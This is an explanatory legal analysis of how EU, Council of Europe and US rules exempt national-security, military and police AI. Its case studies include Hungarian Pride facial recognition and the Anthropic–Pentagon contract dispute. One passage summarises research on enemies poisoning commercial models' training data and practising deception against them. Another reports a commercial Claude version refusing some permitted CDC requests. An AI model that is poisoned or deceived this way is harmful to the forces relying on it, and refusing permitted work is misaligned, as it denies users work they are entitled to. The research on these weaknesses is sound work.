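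The treaty's phrase "related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively" and could cover a system that only partly serves national security. But the exemption is optional, so a state may still apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

Vogiatzoglou finds this exemption particularly hard to justify, because the Council of Europe's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does not exclude national security. All EU members belong to that convention, so they remain liable if an exempt AI system violates someone's rights. The exemption still matters in practice because the AI treaty requires states to assess and reduce risks in advance, while a human rights court usually hears a case years after the damage.

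### National security systems in the United States

American federal law defines the exempt category by what a system does, without asking how serious a threat is. A "national security system" is an information system that an agency, or a contractor working for it, uses for

- intelligence activities;
- cryptologic work related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
- equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon; or
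- another function critical to a military or intelligence mission, which does not include routine payroll, finance, logistics or personnel work.

A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if it handles information that must stay classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. The memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

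Officials can apply this definition more easily than the European one, because they can look up a system's function or classification. But it also covers more systems. A tool that summarises foreign newspapers for intelligence analysts would qualify, even if nothing in them threatens the state. The classification test also gives agencies some control over their own exemption, because they decide what to classify, within rules that the president sets.

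The substitute controls have come mainly from presidents. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI by agencies, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. It also required testing, risk assessment and human oversight for high-impact uses, although senior officials could grant waivers.

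The memorandum carried out part of an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. He then told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Only Congress can change the statutory definition of a national security system, but a president can withdraw the controls on such a system at any time and does not have to publish their replacements.

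| Rules | What is exempt | Can a private company benefit? | What may still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Yes | Data protection law, national law, human rights law |
| GDPR | State activities that safeguard national security | Probably not | National law, human rights law |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Activities related to national security interests, and all national defence matters | Only through its government's choice | Human rights treaties |
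| US rules on agencies' AI | National security systems | Yes, when it runs such a system for an agency | The Constitution, surveillance statutes, presidential and departmental directives |

### Facial recognition at Hungarian Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that effectively banned Pride marches and made it a petty offence to take part in a banned one. The law also let police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, "irrespective of gravity or type" (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). The government said that it was protecting children and did not invoke national security.

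In *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a group of digital rights lawyers and campaigners give the fullest account of how the system appears to work (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025). Police film a demonstration and send a still image to a state forensic institute's system. The software turns the face into a biometric template and compares it with a register that includes photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which, if any, is the suspect.

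If the government had claimed the national security exclusion, it should have lost, because a peaceful march is not capable of seriously destabilising the state. The system was also used to identify people who had committed offences as minor as jaywalking, so national security could not have been its only purpose.

The AI Act therefore applied, but its requirements depended on whether the police searched live or old footage. The ban on live searches by police in public places already applied in 2025, but the Act classifies searches of old footage only as high-risk. A Commission spokesperson said the legality of Hungary's plans would depend on which kind of search the police used, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

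Simon and colleagues argue that the Hungarian system counts as live. The Act's definition includes searches with short delays, and under the Commission's guidelines, a search is live unless the person has probably left the scene by the time it happens. They believe police can connect directly to the register during a demonstration. Heise online's *Pride parades* reported that Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act negotiations for the Parliament, also considered the planned use illegal.

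The legal argument is convincing if the facts are right. But the campaigners inferred the direct connection from Hungarian legislation, and they had asked the police to confirm it. If officers searched the footage a week later, the ban would not apply. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect either, and a system the police already use may not have to meet them until August 2030. The police data protection directive would still have applied. It allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary, which is hard to show for a petty offence.

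No authority has settled the question. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which helped to coordinate a letter from more than 40 organisations to the Commission, wrote in 2026 that the use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged". Its article, *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, and that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people attended in Budapest. The law evidently did not deter everyone, but attendance figures do not show how many people stayed at home because of the cameras.

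Prime Minister Viktor Orbán then lost power in an election in April 2026. On 21 April, the EU Court ruled that Hungary's restrictions on LGBTQ content broke EU law, according to Reuters' *EU court says Hungary's anti-LGBTQ rules breach law* (2026). ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* reports that the Court also found a breach of the GDPR. But the case concerned a 2021 law, not the 2025 facial recognition rules.

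Prosecutors then dropped their charges against Budapest's mayor and an activist in Pécs over the 2025 marches (Human Rights Watch, *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges*, 2026). Police allowed the next Budapest march on 27 June. The journalist Gábor Czene pointed out in the newspaper Népszava that the clause they had used to ban the previous march was still in force that day, and quoted a civil liberties lawyer who warned that police could use the clause again if the political mood changed (*A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, 2026).

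On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to delete the passages on homosexuality and transgender identity from the Child Protection Act. Ellerton (2026), in *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*, describes the vote but does not mention facial recognition. The ban on marches referred to the Child Protection Act, so it may have lost most of its content. The facial recognition power covers every petty offence and is in separate legislation, so deleting those passages would not by itself remove it.

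### Spyware

Spyware is a harder case, because governments do cite national security to justify using it. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, secretly takes over a phone. Its operator can then read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone. In 2021 an international group of journalists reported that Pegasus's likely targets included reporters, lawyers and opposition politicians, some of them in Hungary. Vogiatzoglou calls the affair a bad precedent, in which governments used broad national security claims to avoid EU oversight.

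The AI Act may not apply to spyware even without the national security exclusion in Article 2(3), because the code that breaks into a phone is often ordinary software rather than an AI system. A model that picks out suspicious messages from thousands of stolen ones would be an AI system, and the exclusion would then matter.

The Court's distinction between states and companies also means that a more intrusive method of surveillance can face fewer EU controls. If a government orders a phone company to keep a list of calls, EU law protects the customers. If a security agency uses spyware to copy everything on one customer's phone, it imposes no duty on the company, and EU privacy law may not apply at all. The EU's data protection directive for police would apply if police used the same spyware to investigate ordinary crime, which gives governments a reason to describe an investigation as a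 matter of national security.

The definition of national security should exclude most journalists and opposition politicians, who do not threaten to destabilise the state by doing their jobs. But they can only argue this if they find out that their phones have been hacked. The European Media Freedom Act, whose rules on spyware have applied since August 2025, gives journalists some protection in advance. It generally allows governments to use spyware against them only to investigate serious crimes, and only with approval from a court or another independent authority.

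Other targets depend largely on national oversight and the European Court of Human Rights. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court considered a law allowing the justice minister to approve secret surveillance on national security grounds without asking a judge. Two members of a watchdog group brought the case without having to prove that anyone had spied on them. The court found that the law violated the right to privacy because it could apply to almost anyone and did not provide adequate independent control. Hungary had still not fixed the law at the time of the Pegasus revelations five years later.

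## Military use and systems with both civilian and military customers

Armies buy much of their software from companies that also sell to hospitals, banks and police forces. The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) of the AI Act determines how much of this shared technology the Act covers. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how the word applies. The recital guides judges but creates no duties.

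A company that sells one system to both soldiers and police must make it comply with the Act, because a seller's obligations depend on every purpose for which it offers the system. A user's obligations depend only on its own purpose. An army can therefore use the same system for military work without following the Act, but a purely military system falls under the Act if a police force borrows it, even for a day.

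The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) follow the recital. They treat a company that offers remote biometric identification for both policing and national security as the provider of a dual-use system, which must comply.

Neither the Act nor Recital 24 defines a military or defence purpose. Targeting software plainly has one and a defence ministry's ordinary recruitment software probably doesn't, but software that selects recruits for a tank regiment could be classified either way. Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that international law is the better framework for lethal force and other military activities. This justification is much weaker for payroll software than for a missile.

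### Four systems with mixed uses

If an army buys a civilian face-matching tool and retrains it to recognise enemy commanders in drone footage, the army's version is outside the Act. The company may have tested the original thoroughly, but on street cameras in daylight, and those results are a poor guide to how well the new version matches faces filmed through dust from 500 metres up. The Act doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests after the retraining. For many other products, the exclusion changes almost nothing. Software that counts lorries is not on the high-risk list, so few duties applied to it even before an army adapted it to count tanks.

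Lending a military system to police is harder. If an army lends police a system to find a murder suspect in recorded footage, Recital 24 makes the police responsible for its compliance, unless the system already complies. They would need test results, technical documentation and details of the training data, which the manufacturer may have prepared only for the army, or not at all. Having soldiers run the search wouldn't remove the need for compliance, because its purpose would still be law enforcement.

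The position is less clear if an army unit scanning for saboteurs around its base happens to recognise a wanted burglar and tells the police. The search had a defence purpose, but the arrest would be for ordinary law enforcement. The recital covers using a system for another purpose, but not passing on a result, so a court could decide either way.

In the third case, a company sells one product to both armies and police forces. It must meet all of a provider's duties, even though its military customers have none of a deployer's. If it makes a separate edition for armies only, the provider's duties no longer apply to its military sales. This is not a loophole in the sense used earlier, because the reason for the exclusion covers the military edition even if most of the code is the same.

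The shared code creates a problem for incident reporting. If an army finds that its version mistakes one person for another, it need not tell any regulator, even though police may be relying on the same code. If the company learns of the fault, it must correct the civilian version. But it depends on the army to report the fault, and the army may regard it as secret.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", but the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, so a company that sells a model to the public keeps its duties under the Act even if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. It must document the model and publish a summary of its training content, and the makers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The targeting assistant that the ministry builds on the model is excluded because it is a system.

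If the company trains a model that only the ministry ever receives, a literal reading of the Act would still require the documentation. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend to regulate a purely military model more strictly than a purely military system, but they did not write an exclusion for such models.

The table assumes that the high-risk duties already apply and that each of the first three systems would be high-risk in civilian use.

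| Case | Testing and documentation before use | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian system adapted for an army | Required for the civilian version only | Not required for the army's use |
| Military system lent to police | Required; the police must ensure it | Required for the police use |
| One product sold to both | Required | Required for civilian use only |
| General-purpose model offered to a ministry and the public | Required for the model, not for the ministry's own system | Required of the makers of the most capable models; unclear for military incidents |

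Until December 2027 the exclusion's main effect on systems is to lift the Act's bans.

### Weapons reviews and the Pentagon's directive

The international law that Recital 24 relies on includes one duty to check weapons in advance. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All EU members have joined the protocol.

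Reviewers ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can limit its effects. If a trained model selects the targets, reviewers can't answer the first question without evidence of how often the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. In practice, the review therefore requires some testing, even though the article doesn't mention any.

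The duty to review weapons is binding, but each state reviews its own weapons by its own method, without international inspection, and need not publish the result. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare. A program that summarises intercepted messages almost certainly doesn't.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. It also has a more detailed rule on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires these systems to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

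Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most requirements, but not the legal review.

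Officials and officers must follow the directive, and in some respects it requires more than Article 36. But a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, and a civilian injured by a weapon cannot sue to enforce it. It also does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber operations. A language model that helps an analyst decide which house to watch would usually fall outside both the directive and the duty to review weapons, so the supplier's contract would be one of the few remaining controls.

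### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had such a contract with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200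 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, a warning any manufacturer might give about its product. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI enables things that existing law was "not written to address", although it also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against uses the law doesn't yet address. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

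The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later said that the department had to use software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way", and that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, makes a more careful case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military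 uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

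Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on almost all its claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation by two votes to one |

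In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government had first argued that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this once it was clear that Anthropic lacked the access to do so.

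In its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints, the Washington court by contrast attributed the designation to the company's refusal rather than its opinions. In September the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

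The facts in the California case support that fear only in part. The two restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so a breach would not have switched anything off. But a supplier can also build limits into a model through training. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A commander could reasonably worry about a similar refusal, even for a use the contract allowed.

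Both rulings remain in force for now. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that Lin cancelled one designation, as well as the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and that the government's appeal was still open in October. The Washington ruling leaves the other designation in place, so Anthropic still cannot be used as a subcontractor in the military purchases that designation covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

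Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's main argument that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Congress may settle that point first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that in July a defence bill contained wording that would stop the government from declaring a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

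None of this would oblige the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Michael told reporters that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Contract terms can therefore fill a gap in the law only while the customer needs the product enough to accept them, and the supplier may be unable to check whether the customer complies.

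There is also a fair objection to letting companies fill the gap, because they have no special authority to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. A supplier does know its product's weaknesses better than anyone, so its warnings about autonomous weapons deserve attention. But Congress should decide the limits of surveillance, and under the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses," existing law would set those limits until Congress acted.

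Constantin argues that a European company in the same position could rely only on its contract, because the AI Act excludes military use. That is broadly right. The company would still have to document and test a general-purpose model, but those duties don't give it or a regulator the power to stop a particular military use.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

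*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) stresses that diplomats from the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Most governments seem to want one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. But the convention works by consensus, so the opponents, who include some of the countries most likely to build these weapons, can block an agreement.

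The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second prohibition could apply broadly, since even the developers of large AI models do not fully understand them. According to ABC News, US government lawyers said in court that such models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

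Even a strict treaty would not restrict most military AI, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They do not cover software that proposes a target to an officer, who may have 20 seconds to approve it, or software that identifies suspects in a population.

### Commercial models and the demands of combat

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that putting commercial models into military systems gives an enemy new ways to attack them. These models learn partly from public text and images, where an enemy can plant misleading material. The enemy can also buy access to the same model and practise deceiving it before a war begins. Personal information in the training data may help anyone with access to the model identify and find people. The paper concludes that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate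 from commercial models altogether.

This argument counts against the exclusion, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist these attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. An army that adapts a civilian system loses the legal guarantee of that protection just when an enemy has a reason to attack the system. The army may well demand the protection anyway, since it has more to lose than most customers. A model built only for the armed forces would also have weaknesses, because it would have far fewer users to discover its faults and might be less capable.

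Defenders of the exclusion reply that lawmakers wrote the Act for employers, banks and police forces. Its definition of a serious incident includes a person's death, but a weapon may be intended to kill. A missile-defence system has seconds to respond, so a person cannot usefully review each decision. An army cannot tell enemy soldiers that AI helped to select them as targets. It also cannot easily set an accuracy threshold in advance for an enemy whose vehicles and camouflage it has never seen.

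These are good reasons not to apply the whole Act to weapons, but they don't justify dropping all of its duties, and they hardly apply to the software an army uses in its hospitals and personnel offices. Keeping logs doesn't slow a weapon down. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic testing, so armed forces can evidently accept that duty. A separate military law could keep the testing and logging requirements, redefine an incident as an unintended death or a strike on the wrong target, and have reports sent to inspectors with security clearance. The exclusion allows each EU member to pass such a law but doesn't require it.

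## Partial exemptions for police and border authorities

Unlike armies, police and border authorities are subject to the AI Act, and its list of high-risk uses has a heading for each. But the Act exempts them from some duties that apply to everyone else. Some of these exemptions are small, such as registration in a non-public section of the EU database. The most disputed one lets police use live face recognition in public places for certain purposes, although the Act generally bans it there.

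### The ban on live biometric identification

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Police do this when they compare the faces of passers-by with a database on the spot or after a short delay. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the same device may be able to run both live and later searches.

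A publicly accessible space can be privately owned and require a ticket, so a football stadium counts, but a border crossing point does not. In an airport, the ban covers the common areas but not the zone where officers check passports. Border police could therefore compare everyone in the passport queue with a watchlist without breaching the ban, though the system would probably be high-risk. According to the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, the ban normally does cover the street leading to a crossing point and a nearby forest.

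The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell live systems. It does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy, and Ireland has a partial opt-out.

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack; or
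- to locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

The 16 include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not burglary. One entry, "environmental crime", is much vaguer than the rest.

Police can rely on these exceptions only after their country passes a law that permits them. A country may allow all three objectives, some of them or none. Sweden's parliament approved a law that covers kidnapping, human trafficking, serious crime and threats to life, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. It was due to take effect on 1 July 2026.

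### How police get permission

If police in a country with such a law want to use the system to find a kidnapped girl at a railway station, they must first assess how it affects fundamental rights and register it in the EU database. In an emergency, they may register it later.

Police then ask a court, or an independent authority with binding powers, to approve this particular search. The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that police have limited its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start the search first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

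During the search, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals.

These rules limit whom police may look for, and a judge can shorten the search, but the cameras still have to scan everyone. If 100,000 people pass through the station and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, police will receive about ten false alerts while looking for one girl.

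Verfassungsblog also criticizes the Act for referring to a "specifically targeted individual" rather than a suspect. Police might therefore search for people who are not formally under investigation. The wording has to be wide enough to cover missing children, who are not suspects either. But it leaves police more discretion when they cite a terrorist threat, and the judge then becomes the main safeguard.

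Searches of recorded footage are high-risk rather than banned. Once the high-risk duties apply, police looking for a suspect or convicted person will need approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. They will not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. This exception is large because police often search footage to identify an unknown person.

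### Predicting who will commit a crime

The Act also bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using one, and courts cannot authorise exceptions.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may not use a program that predicts whether a teenager will become a burglar from his address, friends and school record alone. If they have detained him on evidence of a burglary, they may use AI to help estimate whether he will reoffend. The system is then high-risk rather than banned, because it supports an assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

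The Commission interprets this exception generously in its draft guidelines. In one example, a system looks for possible suspects in a child's disappearance by analysing the movements and past crimes of neighbours on the sex offenders' register. The Commission treats this system as high-risk rather than banned, because past criminal behaviour and other verifiable facts can support the assessment. But an old conviction does not connect anyone with this disappearance. If such a conviction is enough to exempt a system from the ban, the ban offers much less protection to people with criminal records. A court could interpret the exception more narrowly.

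Predictions about places fall outside both the ban and the high-risk list, as long as they do not involve profiling individuals. A police force could give each neighbourhood a "criminality score" and send more patrols to the highest-scoring ones. Residents might then face more stops, and the crimes those patrols recorded could raise the score again.

### Which police and border systems are high-risk

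The high-risk list covers five police uses: assessing who might become a victim, detecting lies, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing an individual's risk of offending, and profiling people during investigations. For borders and migration, it covers lie detection, risk assessments of individual travellers, systems that detect or identify people other than by checking travel documents, and help with asylum, visa and residence applications.

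The draft guidelines mostly separate systems that evaluate individuals from systems that deal with objects, places or groups.

| Field | High-risk | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Flagging people as possible extremists from their online posts | Detecting gunshots or weapons |
| Evidence | Checking whether a video is a deepfake | Transcribing, translating or searching files |
| Visas and entry | Ranking applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying | Forecasting migration from anonymous totals |

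A system remains high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The exemption for low-risk systems rarely applies, because it excludes systems that profile people, and most software that scores suspects or travellers does this.

Two video surveillance systems can be classified differently even though officers might stop the same man in response to either one's alert. A system that infers anger is high-risk because it recognises emotions, while one that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance is not high-risk if it does not identify anyone.

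The distinction is even finer at the border. A system might read number plates and find that a car took unusually long to travel between two points. The system is high-risk if it then flags a named traveller as a possible irregular migrant, but not if it sends the car to a separate lane for a technical inspection, even if guards routinely check the passengers there too. The result may be the same in both cases for someone driving alone.

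A border authority could exploit this by describing a search for people as a search for cars. The draft guidelines try to prevent that by requiring the authority to use the alert only to manage vehicles. Their rule against splitting a system into parts also applies, for example if one program calculates the overstay rate for each route and a simple set of rules applies those rates to named people.

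### The emergency route

Article 46 of the text adopted by the European Union (2024) lets a market surveillance authority permit the use of a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts only while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay.

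Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without this permission if public security urgently requires it or someone's life is in imminent danger. They must request permission during or after the use, but the article sets no 24-hour limit like the one for live identification. If permission is refused, they must stop and discard the results.

This route delays the assessment but does not remove the requirements. The authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which may be difficult when the provider has not finished the tests that would prove it. Discarding the system's results also cannot undo an arrest that police have already made.

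Statewatch's *Automating Authority* objects that the exception assumes AI powerful enough to save society from sudden threats, and doubts that such a system exists. But an emergency could justify using a much more ordinary system. If a flood overwhelmed a call centre, a new program that ranked emergency calls might save lives. The stronger objection is that untested software may fail when people most depend on it.

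### The delay for large EU databases

The Act allows extra time for AI components of the EU's large databases for policing, borders and migration to comply. The EU's *Annex X* lists the laws governing these databases, starting with those on the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts about people and objects. The other databases hold records on visas, asylum seekers, border crossings, travel permits and the convictions of non-EU citizens.

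Components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The 2026 amendments changed neither date, but they did postpone the high-risk duties. In the consolidated text that EduVerse reprints, this appears to produce an odd sequence for high-risk components:

| When the component enters service | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
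| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, under the general rule for public authorities |
| From 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

A component launched in July 2027 would therefore get almost five months longer than one launched that September. Lawmakers probably did not intend this.

Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, is building tools to profile and assess travellers. Under the draft guidelines, systems that flag visa applicants as security or migration risks are high-risk. If eu-LISA introduced such a system before August 2027, it could run without complying for three years after other new high-risk systems had to comply. The Act's bans and data protection law already apply to these databases, so Statewatch overstates the delay when it calls it "a total exemption from the law until 2030".

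### What the police data protection directive still requires

The EU's data protection directive for police, Directive 2016/680, is the main substitute for the AI Act's high-risk duties while those duties are on hold. The Act does not replace the directive. Police need a legal basis for processing personal data, and the data must be accurate and relevant to a stated purpose. They may process biometric data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

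The directive also bans fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless national law allows them and gives people the right to human intervention. Police must not use profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Before high-risk processing, they must assess its effects on people's rights and, in some cases, consult the data protection authority.

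The EU's Law Enforcement Directive regulates police forces rather than the companies that sell them software, so, like the GDPR, it does not require those companies to test their products. Police must log who consulted or disclosed data, but those logs may not explain why a model produced a match. Police can also refuse to tell people what data they hold about them if this would harm an investigation.

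The directive's protection also depends on national law. Verfassungsblog points out that Italy and the Netherlands copied the article on sensitive data into their own law without adding specific rules. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, considers this insufficient. Under the AI Act's preamble, the Act's rules on live identification take precedence over this article, so the lack of specific national rules matters most for searches of recorded footage.

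Border guards fall under the directive when they investigate or prevent crime. The GDPR normally applies when they examine a visa application or decide whether to let someone enter.

### How governments won the exceptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live identification with exceptions for police, which EU governments wanted to widen. According to the digital rights group CDT, their 2022 position added exceptions for threats to critical infrastructure and health, and for any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years. It also excluded border control areas from the ban. The European Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023.

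Investigate Europe analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors, as its journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. In October 2023, Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain already used it and held the Council presidency during the final negotiations. In November, Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic argued against a total ban on such tools.

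France wanted to let police use signs of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The final ban on sorting people by their biometric data does not cover categorising such data in law enforcement. France and six other governments also wanted to let police use live identification for more crimes. Greece demanded an exclusion for prisons and border zones, and the Act's preamble now contains one.

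Police forces lobbied too. Statewatch obtained a document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, with "important changes in the Council position" on biometrics and the publication of police AI systems. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the governments did ask for similar changes.

Agence Europe judged that the governments had the upper hand on security when the negotiations ended on 8 December 2023. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification. It had also voted to ban emotion recognition in policing and migration, according to Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal*, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education. The governments in turn accepted a fixed list of crimes and a requirement that a court or independent authority approve each live search.

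The governments' best argument is that a complete ban would stop police from searching for a kidnapped child with cameras they already have. France argued that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role". This argument is weaker because the ban on live identification doesn't prohibit sales, so it gives companies little reason to leave.

The Act only lets each country decide whether to legalise live facial recognition in public, but the campaign network EDRi complains that it has "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". The Act does give governments a ready-made list of acceptable uses, and Sweden's law closely resembles that list.

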